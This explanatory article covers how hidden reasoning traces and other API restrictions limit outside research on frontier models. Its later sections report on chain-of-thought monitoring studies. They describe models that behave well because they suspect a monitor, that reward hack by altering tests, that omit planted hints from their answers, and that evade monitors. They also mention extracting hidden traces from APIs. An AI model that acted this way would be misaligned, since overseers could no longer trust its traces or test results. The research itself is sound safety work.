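# How API restrictions limit what outside researchers can measure in frontier AI models

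## What a model API returns and how researchers measure with it

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest language models through APIs. A customer's program sends text to a model on the company's servers and receives a reply, and the customer pays according to the amount of text sent and received. Outsiders cannot download these models, so most people who want to study them use the same paid connection as commercial customers.

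These outside researchers work in universities, in nonprofits or on their own, and have ordinary customer access with no special agreement with the developer. Since 2024, developers have restricted that access. They now hide the text a model writes while it works through a problem. They have also stopped returning certain probabilities, removed settings, and begun to warn or refuse users who try to see the hidden text. How each change affects research depends on how a model produces a reply.

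### Why outside results matter

Developers test their own models and publish results at release, but they choose the tests and which runs to report. Third-party research exists so that companies "do not grade their own homework", as Kevin Klyman and co-authors write in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders bring other methods and can find blind spots in a company's own testing.

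*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 sources that appeared afterwards, 211 of them wholly from third parties. Developers reported little on bias, privacy, environmental cost and similar subjects, and what they did report was often superficial. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance across groups more broadly and rigorously. Part of the gap in rigour probably comes from how the sources were selected, since the team kept only peer-reviewed papers from its third-party literature search but included developers' blog posts and press releases. Only developers, however, can say with authority where their training data came from.

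That comparison leaves out tests for dangerous capabilities, which a few organisations run by arrangement with developers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even their access is often limited to the API and depends on the developer's discretion.

### From prompt to answer

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used this question as a worked example for OpenAI's GPT-3: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The right answer is B. Anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets that both ends count would choose A.

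The server first cuts this prompt into tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (2022) explains that GPT-3's trained parameters stay fixed, so the same text gives the same probabilities each time. On commercial servers, the probabilities are only roughly the same. The early GPT-3 interface could display the five or six most likely tokens at each position, which together typically accounted for 80 to 100% of the probability.

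APIs that return these numbers usually give them as log-probabilities, or logprobs. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token. A value of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts news headlines into categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it gives "Art" a log-probability of −0.028, or 97.23%, and "Sports" −4.278, or 1.39%. A high probability means that the model is certain of its answer, but the answer can still be wrong.

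The server then draws one token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. Temperature controls how random this draw is. Near 0, the most probable token is almost always chosen, while higher values make the others more likely. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its early style of API, lists several more controls over this step. A user can limit the draw to the most probable tokens (top-p), raise or lower a particular token's probability, even making it certain or impossible, and supply a seed number so that repeated requests return the same or nearly the same output.

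The system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit. Because the model is always continuing a text, the user can in principle write the beginning of the reply, which is called prefill. For example, the user can supply "The answer is A, because" and the model continues from there.

Reasoning models use the same loop to generate a reasoning trace and then an answer. The trace, also called the raw chain of thought, is the full text the model generates before its answer. For the list question, it might be "100 − 25 = 75, but both ends count, so 76". Every new token depends on all the text before it, so the model computes its answer partly from the trace. OpenAI says a trace can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, and it bills for all of them. Users control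 this mainly through reasoning effort, a setting that determines roughly how much the model reasons but doesn't fix the number of tokens.

When a model writes a trace before answering, a researcher may also learn very little from log-probabilities that cover only the final answer. Once a trace has ended in "76", the letter B is almost certain, even if the model nearly settled on 75 a few lines earlier. The informative probabilities are those of the tokens inside the trace.

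The server has all of this data whether or not the customer receives it. The model has to compute the probabilities before it can write a token, and the trace is ordinary text. An article from the Asimov's Addendum newsletter, republished by O'Reilly, therefore calls withholding this data a policy choice rather than a technical limitation. It grants that developers have reasons, chiefly the fear of distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's outputs.

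### One question through two APIs

Hendrycks and colleagues ended their prompts to GPT-3 with "Answer:" and took the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's choice. Suppose that for the list question the API returned log-probabilities of −0.51 for B and −1.20 for A (invented figures). These correspond to a 60% probability for B, the right answer, and 30% for A, the off-by-one mistake. From a single request, the researcher learns which answer the model would choose and how much probability it gave to the mistake.

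Across the test's 57 subjects, the largest GPT-3 answered 43.9% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Researchers also used the probabilities to find that the model's average confidence could be as much as 24 percentage points away from its accuracy, which they could not have learned from the answers alone.

For a current reasoning model, OpenAI's sample reply contains a summary of the reasoning (which the request had asked for), the answer, and an empty log-probability field. A separate usage record gives the number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to the same feature in its Claude models, shows a reasoning field that is either empty or holds a summary written by a different model. The reply also includes an encrypted reasoning block, a copy of the trace that the customer cannot read but sends back so that the model can continue from it.

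For the list question, the difference comes to roughly this:

| | Early completion-style API | Current reasoning-model API |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The letter B | The letter B, perhaps with an explanation |
| Probabilities | Log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Usually none |
| Reasoning | None, unless the prompt asks for steps, which then appear in full | A token count, an optional summary and an encrypted reasoning block |
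| Settings | Temperature, top-p, seed, adjustments to single tokens | Reasoning effort and a cap on total tokens; some models reject temperature |

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), a study from the changeover between APIs, had to measure GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differently. Both models judged pairs of arguments on a numbered scale. GPT-3.5 still ran on the older API, so the researchers could weight each point on the scale by its probability and get a continuous score. For GPT-4, the stronger model, they had only the single answer it gave, which is a cruder measurement.

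Researchers can recover some of this information by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes this as the fallback for closed models, though it gives up the efficiency that made probabilities attractive. In the tennis headline example, an answer with a probability of 1.39% turns up about once in 72 requests, so a decent estimate takes many hundreds of requests, whereas one request would be enough with log-probabilities.

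### Observing a model and experimenting on it

Researchers observe a model when they read its answers, traces or probabilities as returned. In an experiment, they change one input or setting, keep the rest fixed and check whether the output differs. Observation can show that a model picks B. To find out whether it picks B because of the number or the letter, a researcher has to swap the options so that 76 is beside A, and ask again.

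In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did both. They put 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys to nine models and read the log-probabilities of the answer letters. They converted these into probabilities that added up to one and compared each model's distribution of answers with that of human respondents. This observational part of the study found that the models' answers differed from the general public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change.

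They then put a description before the question, such as an instruction to answer as a Democrat, and checked whether the model's answers moved towards that group's. Most models' answers did, modestly. To check the method, they also shuffled the order of the options, which changed the scores slightly but not the ranking of the models. Both halves of the study relied on log-probabilities, and OpenAI's API at the time returned up to 100 of these per position.

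Researchers can still change a prompt easily, but holding everything else fixed is harder because they cannot see everything that happens between the prompt and the reply. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a commercial system may add hidden instructions, filters or further models, so an outsider cannot tell which part produced a behaviour. The model under a given name can also change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise prime numbers in March 2023 and again in June, after an update. Scores under the same model name differed by as much as 60%.

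Settings alone can change a result substantially. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a case published by OpenAI in which two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark from 13.3% to 38.3%. One setting kept hidden reasoning from turn to turn, and the other condensed long conversations. Anyone comparing two models needs to know that such settings match, but often cannot make them match. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) ran its own generative models at a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, but had to use the providers' defaults for the commercial models because Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature setting.

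An API can also allow an intervention but hide most of its effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam and compared models' answers with and without it, which requires only control of the prompt. But some models produced several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning and then returned a single number with no explanation. The judge could grade only the visible answer, and the only data on the reasoning was a token count. In such cases, an outside researcher can see that the red herring changed an answer, but not at which step.

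Other experiments would change the trace itself. A researcher might insert "100 − 25 = 75" and see whether the answer changes to A. If the answer stays at B, the model was not relying on that line. These tests measure faithfulness, which is how far a trace reflects what led the model to its answer. They need an API that accepts a trace the user has written.

### Four kinds of restriction

Some API restrictions withhold signals that the server has, such as the reasoning trace or log-probabilities. This mainly limits what researchers can observe, but it also affects experiments whose outcomes they would measure from those signals. Other restrictions remove controls, such as temperature, prefill or the ability to edit earlier turns of a conversation. Researchers may still see as much as before, but they can no longer vary one thing at a time.

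Limits on volume restrict how much researchers can test without removing any signal or setting. Rate limits cap the requests or tokens an account may use in a given time, and researchers without large budgets can't afford large tests. With too few attempts, researchers can't distinguish a real difference between two models from chance. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results.

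Developers also use terms of service, refusals and account suspensions to block certain uses. Klyman and co-authors reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found none that fully protected good-faith outside research. These restrictions can rule out tests that would otherwise be easy to run through the API.

Working around one restriction often leads researchers into another. If an API doesn't return log-probabilities, they can estimate them by repeating a question hundreds of times, but then they run into the rate limit. If it doesn't return a reasoning trace, they can ask the model to set out its internal reasoning in the answer, but several Claude models may refuse this request under a category Anthropic calls "reasoning_extraction".

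## How developers came to hide the reasoning trace

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024 and withheld their reasoning traces from the start. People using the ChatGPT website saw a summary of the model's steps. API customers got no reasoning text, although they paid for every reasoning token. Willison (2024), who builds software on language models, objected the same day in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. He called it a big step backwards that he could run a complex prompt without seeing how the model had dealt with it.

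Other companies didn't follow at once. In December 2024 Google still returned the trace of an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, through its API. It stopped around January 2025. In *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a staff member told customers that traces would now appear only in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. Researchers could still read traces there one at a time, but they could no longer use a program to collect them through the API. They need a program for any test of more than a few dozen questions.

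Anthropic took the opposite course that February, announcing in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that customers would see the raw trace of its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It expected this to help users check answers, and said its own researchers had looked for deception by comparing a model's trace with its reply to the user. But Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for later models. In April, xAI released Grok 3 Mini, and Box, a cloud storage company that offered the model to its customers, noted that its raw traces were also accessible.

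This openness was brief. In May 2025, at its I/O conference, Google replaced the traces in AI Studio with summaries, which it also began to offer through the API. Anthropic released Claude 4 the same month, also with summaries. At first this changed little for Claude's users. Anthropic said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarising, and it showed the rest in full. It also kept returning full traces for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

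Anthropic also began to encrypt more of the trace. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it encrypted only passages that might be harmful, such as those about dangerous weapons, and expected to do so rarely. With Claude 4, it encrypted the full trace, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud. xAI later moved towards summaries, which Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1* describes for a coding model that xAI released in late August 2025.

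Anthropic later cut back the summaries too. Summaries from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 open with a few lines that are more detailed than the rest. Those from Claude Mythos Preview lack this opening. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, customers get no summary unless they ask for one.

### The protest over Gemini

Google's decision to replace Gemini's reasoning traces with summaries drew a long protest on its developer forum, beginning with Ji_LingXuan's post *Massive Regression*. Most of those who replied had used the traces for debugging. When Gemini gave a bad answer, they could find the sentence where it had misread the instructions and then rewrite their prompt. With only a summary, they had to guess where it had gone wrong.

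One user had noticed that Gemini's traces identified flaws in his work that its answers left out or obscured with praise. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A model that praises bad work may have missed the flaw, or it may have identified the flaw and left it out of the answer. The trace gives researchers some evidence of which happened.

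Google's staff accepted much of the criticism. They conceded in one reply in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed. In another, Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, wrote that the case for raw traces was clear and that Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He could imagine them becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models took on longer tasks. Models have since taken on much longer tasks, but Google's API still returns only summaries.

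### What customers get in late 2026

None of the four largest American developers of closed models now returns a raw trace to ordinary API customers.

| Developer and recent model | Encrypted reasoning block | Reasoning summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | With all reasoning | Only on request |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | When OpenAI does not store the conversation | Only on request, and some accounts must first pass an identity check |
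| Google, Gemini 4 | With the model's reasoning | Only on request |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | With every reply from its Responses API | Available |

Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw trace, and OpenAI says it does not expose raw reasoning tokens. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's API guide, the API returns an answer by default and a summary on request. The best guide for Gemini 4 is *Pensando*, from the Portuguese edition of Google Cloud's documentation, which lists the Gemini 4 models and says summaries are available for Gemini 2.5 and later. It also says customers can inspect the entire thinking process on a website called Agent Studio, but the panel it describes there shows summarised steps. According to xAI's *Reasoning*, Grok 4.7 provides summaries and an encrypted copy of the trace.

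OpenAI still asks some customers to verify their organisation before it sends them reasoning summaries, as it did for GPT-5. It says customers "may need to" do this for its latest reasoning models, "to ensure safe deployment". Verified customers still do not receive the raw trace. *Reasoning*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, also warns that some OpenAI accounts require verification. Neither source specifies which accounts. Two researchers running the same test on the same model may therefore get different data, one with summaries and the other without.

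### Summaries, encrypted blocks and billing

When a researcher asks a current Claude model a question and requests a summary of its reasoning, Claude generates the trace on Anthropic's server. A second model, which the researcher did not choose and cannot test separately, then condenses the trace into the text the researcher receives. Claude never receives this summary, so it has no effect on the answer. Kilpatrick made the same point about Gemini when he called its summaries "purely cosmetic". If a step is missing from the summary, the researcher can't tell whether Claude skipped it or the summariser dropped it.

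Suppose the researcher then asks how many of those numbers are even. An API request usually carries the whole conversation so far, because the server does not have to remember it. To continue properly, Claude also needs its earlier trace, which the researcher has never seen. The researcher's program supplies it by sending back the encrypted reasoning block from the first reply along with the second question. The server decrypts the block, uses it to check that Claude really produced the reasoning, and puts the original trace back into the model's prompt. The server ignores any new reasoning that the researcher types into the block's empty text field, which is one of several limits on editing conversations.

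OpenAI also lets customers leave the conversation on its servers and send only an identifier. Both methods work through its newer Responses API, which it recommends for reasoning models. Goedecke, a software developer, accepts that OpenAI may want to keep its traces secret but finds its marketing of the new API "a bit underhanded". He says that OpenAI presents it as simpler and more flexible when it is a workaround for the company's decision to hide the traces, and that reasoning models do worse through the older API. A researcher who runs old test code on a new model may therefore test it without its earlier reasoning and blame the model for the lower score. Carrying hidden reasoning from turn to turn was one of the two settings behind GPT-5.6 Sol's jump in score on ARC-AGI-3.

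Customers pay for the full trace, however much of it they see. In one Google Cloud example, a Gemini model solves the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0 in an exchange of 1,525 tokens, 886 of which are reasoning. Anthropic warns that the billed token count will not match the visible one, and that turning the summary off makes replies start sooner but does not lower the price. A model can also reach its token limit while it is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for the reasoning and may get no answer. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output when customers first try these models.

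One developer in the Gemini thread complained that nobody outside Google could now verify the token count. Customers could have estimated it from the full trace, but a summary has a different length, so they have only the total Google reports. Researchers who use token counts to measure how much reasoning a model did also depend on this unverifiable total.

### Keeping the trace fit for monitoring

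In 2024 OpenAI listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace among its reasons for hiding the reasoning trace. It explained only the monitoring argument in detail, in a passage that Willison quotes. A trace might show that a model is trying to manipulate a user, but only if the model can write its reasoning unaltered. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its trace polite and within policy, the model might learn to keep manipulating users without showing it in the trace. OpenAI therefore decided not to train traces for policy compliance or user preferences. Without that training, a trace can contain text that the company does not want customers to read, so it hides the whole trace.

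OpenAI now monitors reasoning traces as part of its safety work, an option it wanted to keep open in 2024. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists this monitoring among the company's layers of defence, alongside safety training and behavioural tests.

The argument that an untrained trace should be hidden is weaker. Anthropic also left its standard character training out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace, but it published the trace with a warning that the text would sound more detached than Claude's answers and would include some wrong or half-finished thoughts. A developer can evidently leave a trace untrained and still publish it, if it accepts awkward text. Hiding the trace does protect against a future temptation, since a company whose customers complain about the trace has a reason to start cleaning it up in training.

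Anthropic raised a related concern that it called much more speculative. If models learn during training that people will read their reasoning, they might reason less predictably or deliberately hide some thoughts. OpenAI's finding that reasoning models struggle to control their traces makes this less pressing for now. But models might still learn such control with further training, and Anthropic expected the problem to grow as models become more capable.

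Even if the argument is right, it only supports monitoring by the developer. Outsiders who want to know whether a model's trace shows signs of manipulation have to rely on what the developer reports.

### Readability and misuse

User experience is a good reason to keep traces out of a consumer app. Kilpatrick said that very few people who use the Gemini app would read them. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who teaches AI at Arizona State University, said that most users can't understand raw traces. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that shows its reasoning, produced 30 pages of what he called "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. His cynical guess was that OpenAI hid o1's traces partly so nobody would notice how incoherent they were.

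Unlike someone using an app, an API customer controls what appears on the screen. In December 2024, when Google still returned traces, its documentation advised developers to consider how much of the trace to show their users. Kilpatrick also said that Google had left traces in AI Studio because developers needed them. Readability therefore justifies hiding the trace by default, as Anthropic now does with summaries, but it does little to justify removing the option to receive it.

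Kambhampati's deeper objection is that a trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Developers often train reasoning models by checking only the final result, which does not directly reward an accurate account of the steps. Anthropic found that its own models very often based decisions on factors that did not appear in their traces. These are good reasons to interpret traces carefully, but they do little to justify hiding them, because researchers have to read a trace to measure its faithfulness.

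Anthropic currently says it returns summaries because they preserve the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse". It does not define misuse there, but in 2025 it warned that people might study the trace to find better ways around Claude's safeguards, and that the trace itself might contain harmful material, for example about cyberattacks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic addressed the second danger more narrowly, by encrypting the harmful part of the trace and telling the user that the rest was unavailable. That approach relies on a filter catching every dangerous passage, and a missed passage does more harm as models become more capable. It also doesn't stop people from studying harmless traces to learn how the safeguards work. The case for hiding more is therefore stronger now than it was in 2025, although Anthropic has not shown that hiding everything was necessary.

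### Distillation

Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on its reasoning, a practice called distillation. A rival's model can learn far more from a trace than from a bare answer, because the trace also contains the intermediate steps, including mistakes and corrections. Kambhampati likewise told VentureBeat that competitors could use raw traces for distillation.

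OpenAI's API deletes encrypted reasoning blocks from a conversation when the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account. OpenAI now openly describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. Without a rule like this, a customer might pass a strong model's reasoning to a weaker model and try to get the weaker one to repeat it.

Hiding reasoning traces has not stopped rivals from building reasoning models. OpenAI never gave customers o1's raw traces, yet by May 2025 one developer in the Gemini thread found DeepSeek R1 more useful than Gemini because R1 still showed its reasoning. DeepSeek may have learned from other models' answers or developed its methods independently. VentureBeat describes experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully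 chosen traces. If this holds for the strongest models, a copier can get much of the value from correct answers, which every API has to return.

Distillation became a national security issue in September 2026, when three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In a Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

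By the time of the accusation, OpenAI had hidden its traces for two years, and Google and Anthropic had returned summaries for more than one. If the agencies are right about the scale, either answers and summaries are enough for useful distillation, or the accused companies found a way to get the traces. Both explanations are plausible. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's blog post from August 2026, discusses a paper that showed how to extract traces from closed models. Hiding the traces may still have slowed the copying or made it more expensive, but nobody outside the companies involved has the data to say by how much.

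The harm to outside researchers is easier to see. A company intent on copying a model can pay for extraction and spread its requests over many accounts. A university group that tried the same methods would risk warnings or losing its account, so in practice it works with the summary of the reasoning trace.

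## What is lost when only a summary can be read

A summary of a reasoning trace is often enough for a customer who wants to know roughly how a model solved a problem. But safety researchers usually read traces for remarks that don't reappear in the model's answer. Such a remark may be one line in a trace of many thousands of tokens, and a summary has to leave out most of the trace, so it may omit the remark.

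### What researchers look for in a trace

Some remarks in a trace show that the model suspects it is being tested. Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation and check whether it misbehaves, so a good result means less if the model behaved well because it thought someone was watching. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has published passages from traces in which this happens. In one, the instructions forbid the model to use code for intermediate calculations. It considers using code anyway, realises that a monitor could see the code it had run, and decides to comply. A researcher who saw only the model's actions would record that it followed the instructions.

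Other remarks reveal a plan to cheat. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, monitor a stronger reasoning model for reward hacking during training. The stronger model often wrote down its plan outright in its traces, and GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking when it could read them than when it saw only actions and outputs.

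In their position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should invest in chain-of-thought monitoring. They also warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose the ability to do it through their training choices.

### The planted-hint test

Researchers also check whether a model's trace mentions what influenced its answer. They usually don't know the real influence, so they introduce one themselves.

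Suppose a researcher asks a model how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, where the right answer is B (76) and the tempting mistake is A (75). The researcher asks several times without a hint to confirm that the model answers B, then adds a line such as "A mathematics professor thinks the answer is A" and asks several more times. If the model now regularly answers A, the hint caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different. The researcher then searches the trace and the answer for any mention of the professor. If neither contains one, the model has left out the hint that changed its answer.

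Most of this still works on a closed model, because it requires only control of the prompt. The last step is harder, because a summary that never mentions the professor may have left out a line of the reasoning such as "the professor thinks A, so I'll go with A".

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) ran a version of the test on 12 open-weight models, whose full traces anyone can read. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which also supplied the list question, and from GPQA, a graduate-level science set. Young used six kinds of misleading hint: a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key, a visual pattern, metadata and the grading system.

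In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to, which Young counted as following the hint. Young then searched the trace and the answer separately for keywords, such as "professor", "expert" and "authority" for the first kind of hint.

| Trace mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
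| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The headline figure of 55.4% is a share of all the cases where the model followed the hint. In 63% of the 9,222 cases where the trace mentioned the hint, the answer left it out.

The models differed widely. Five left the hint out of the answer alone in more than 80% of cases: MiniMax-M2.5, GPT-OSS-120B, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B did so in only 19.6%. The other models were OLMo-3-7B-Think, QwQ-32B, ERNIE-4.5-21B, Seed-1.6-Flash, Nemotron-Nano-9B and DeepSeek-R1. The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged deferring to a professor fairly often, but were much less likely to acknowledge using a stolen answer key or sticking to an earlier answer.

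Much of the gap comes from very short answers. In most of the cases from the worst models, the answer was a single letter, with no room for an explanation. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned its way to A, noticed that the answer key listed C, wrote "I'll go with C" and answered "C". Someone who reads only that answer misses the important fact that the model switched to match the key, but the model wasn't necessarily hiding it.

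On a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1 gave a medical reason for option B in its reasoning trace. In its answer, it then argued for D, the option the hint pointed to, with an explanation about dilute urine that appears nowhere in the trace. Someone who read only the answer would take that explanation for the model's real reason.

The counts are rough. Keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent" can turn up by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens, and a model can refer to a hint without using any of them. Young's definition of following a hint also counts ordinary mistakes that happen to match the hint. Some replies hit a length limit before the answer was complete, although Young puts the effect at three percentage points at most.

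The study is only indirect evidence about closed models. Young tested none of them, and the range from 19.6% to 94.7% is too wide to predict where another model would fall. GPT-OSS-120B comes from OpenAI and never mentioned the hint in 819 answers, but it is a much weaker model than GPT-6.2 Astra, and a different training process could change how often a model mentions hints. Customers of closed models can also request a summary, which might have mentioned the hint. Young measured what readers lose when they see only the answer, so they probably lose less with a summary, though how much less is unknown.

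### What monitors can find in a summary

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) comes closest to testing summaries directly. The researchers added irrelevant details to prompts and checked whether these changed what seven models did. For example, a request to choose a flight might mention in passing that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. A monitor built on GPT-5 then read the model's reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the model. This task was easier than real-world monitoring because the researchers told the monitor exactly which detail to look for.

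The monitor read full traces for Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b. It read only summaries for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, because that was all Anthropic's API returned.

In everyday choices such as the flight booking, the monitor detected the detail's influence in only 16% of changed decisions, and in no more than 40% for any single model. Detection rose to 62% when the prompt explicitly told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had, because the models tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning. In another task, the correct answers to all the worked examples were in the same position, and models often copied the pattern. Detection averaged 5% across six of the seven models. Full traces were available for three of those six, so summaries can't explain why the monitor failed on them.

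Summaries also kept some of the evidence. The researchers rewrote some details as chains of facts, so that a model had to connect many facts to learn that an airline had mistreated its staff. Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Opus 4.5 and from 6% to 63% for Sonnet 4.5. When a model had to take many steps to work out the detail that influenced it, some of those steps evidently appeared in the summary.

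A summary may be more likely to omit a concern that the model mentions only briefly. In a coding task, the researchers told models to acknowledge non-technical concerns briefly, then focus on the technical analysis. The monitor's detection rate fell from 74% to 22% for Sonnet 4.5 but barely changed from 100% for GLM-4.7, whose full trace it could read. The summariser may have dropped Sonnet's brief acknowledgement, or the two models may simply differ.

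To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the same monitor both the trace and the summary of the same response. No one seems to have published such a controlled comparison for a closed model. Developers could run one because they have both texts. Outside researchers could summarise the traces of an open-weight model themselves, but they would be testing their own summariser rather than Anthropic's or Google's. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that traces recovered from closed models were more detailed than the summaries, but they relied on examples and did not measure the difference over a large sample.

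Studies that compare many models can easily mix full reasoning with summaries of it. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models about 41,000 prompts each, many of them harmful requests. Two of the 15 models then scored the reasoning and the answers for safety. Every model's reasoning scored worse on average than its answers, but the largest gap, for Gemini-Pro-3.1, was only 0.0278 on a scale from 1 to 5.

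The paper's 15 models included two from the Claude 4.5 family and two Gemini models. The APIs for these four return summaries of their reasoning, so what the paper calls their reasoning traces were presumably summaries. If a summariser removes harmful passages, these models will look safer than open-weight models that reason in the same way.

### When the full trace misleads

Full traces can also be misleading, which weakens the complaint about losing them. In 11.8% of Young's cases, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint. An earlier Anthropic study that Young cites found that reasoning models acknowledged the influence of some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. In a companion study, Young also found that changing only the classifier could shift a model's measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

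Defenders of monitoring reply that these tests use questions a model could answer without a trace, so the trace may be a justification written after the model has in effect chosen its answer. On harder problems, the model needs its written steps, so they should reveal more. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this idea on four open-weight models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

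One of their tasks was a difficult medical diagnosis. They measured how often a model gave the right diagnosis when the prompt included a fact such as the patient's sex, and how often it did so without that fact. If these rates are p₁ and p₀, and p₁ is the higher, the share of right answers that depended on the fact is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model is right 50% of the time when told the patient's sex and 40% of the time when not told, at least a fifth of its right answers in the first condition depended on that information. To ensure the model needed its reasoning trace, the researchers kept only cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without one. Sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, and the traces almost never acknowledged it. A model might, for example, need its trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the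 patient's sex into account in a single step that it never writes down.

A trace can also be invalid even when the answer is correct. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained very small models on artificial school maths problems, which let a program check every step of a trace. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these traces had correct arithmetic and grammar and went wrong only by combining the wrong quantities, a mistake that a human reader could easily miss. Results from models this small are weak evidence about current ones, and an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model computed its answer some other way. But the results do mean that a correct answer is poor evidence that the steps in the trace are valid.

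These studies mostly undermine conclusions drawn from what a trace leaves out. A trace containing "the answer key says C, I'll go with C" is strong evidence that the hint affected the answer, but a hint that doesn't appear in the trace may still have determined the answer. A researcher with full traces can therefore find individual cases of cheating or test awareness, but cannot certify that a model is free of them. A researcher with only summaries may miss many of the individual cases too.

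Even full traces may become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their traces when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

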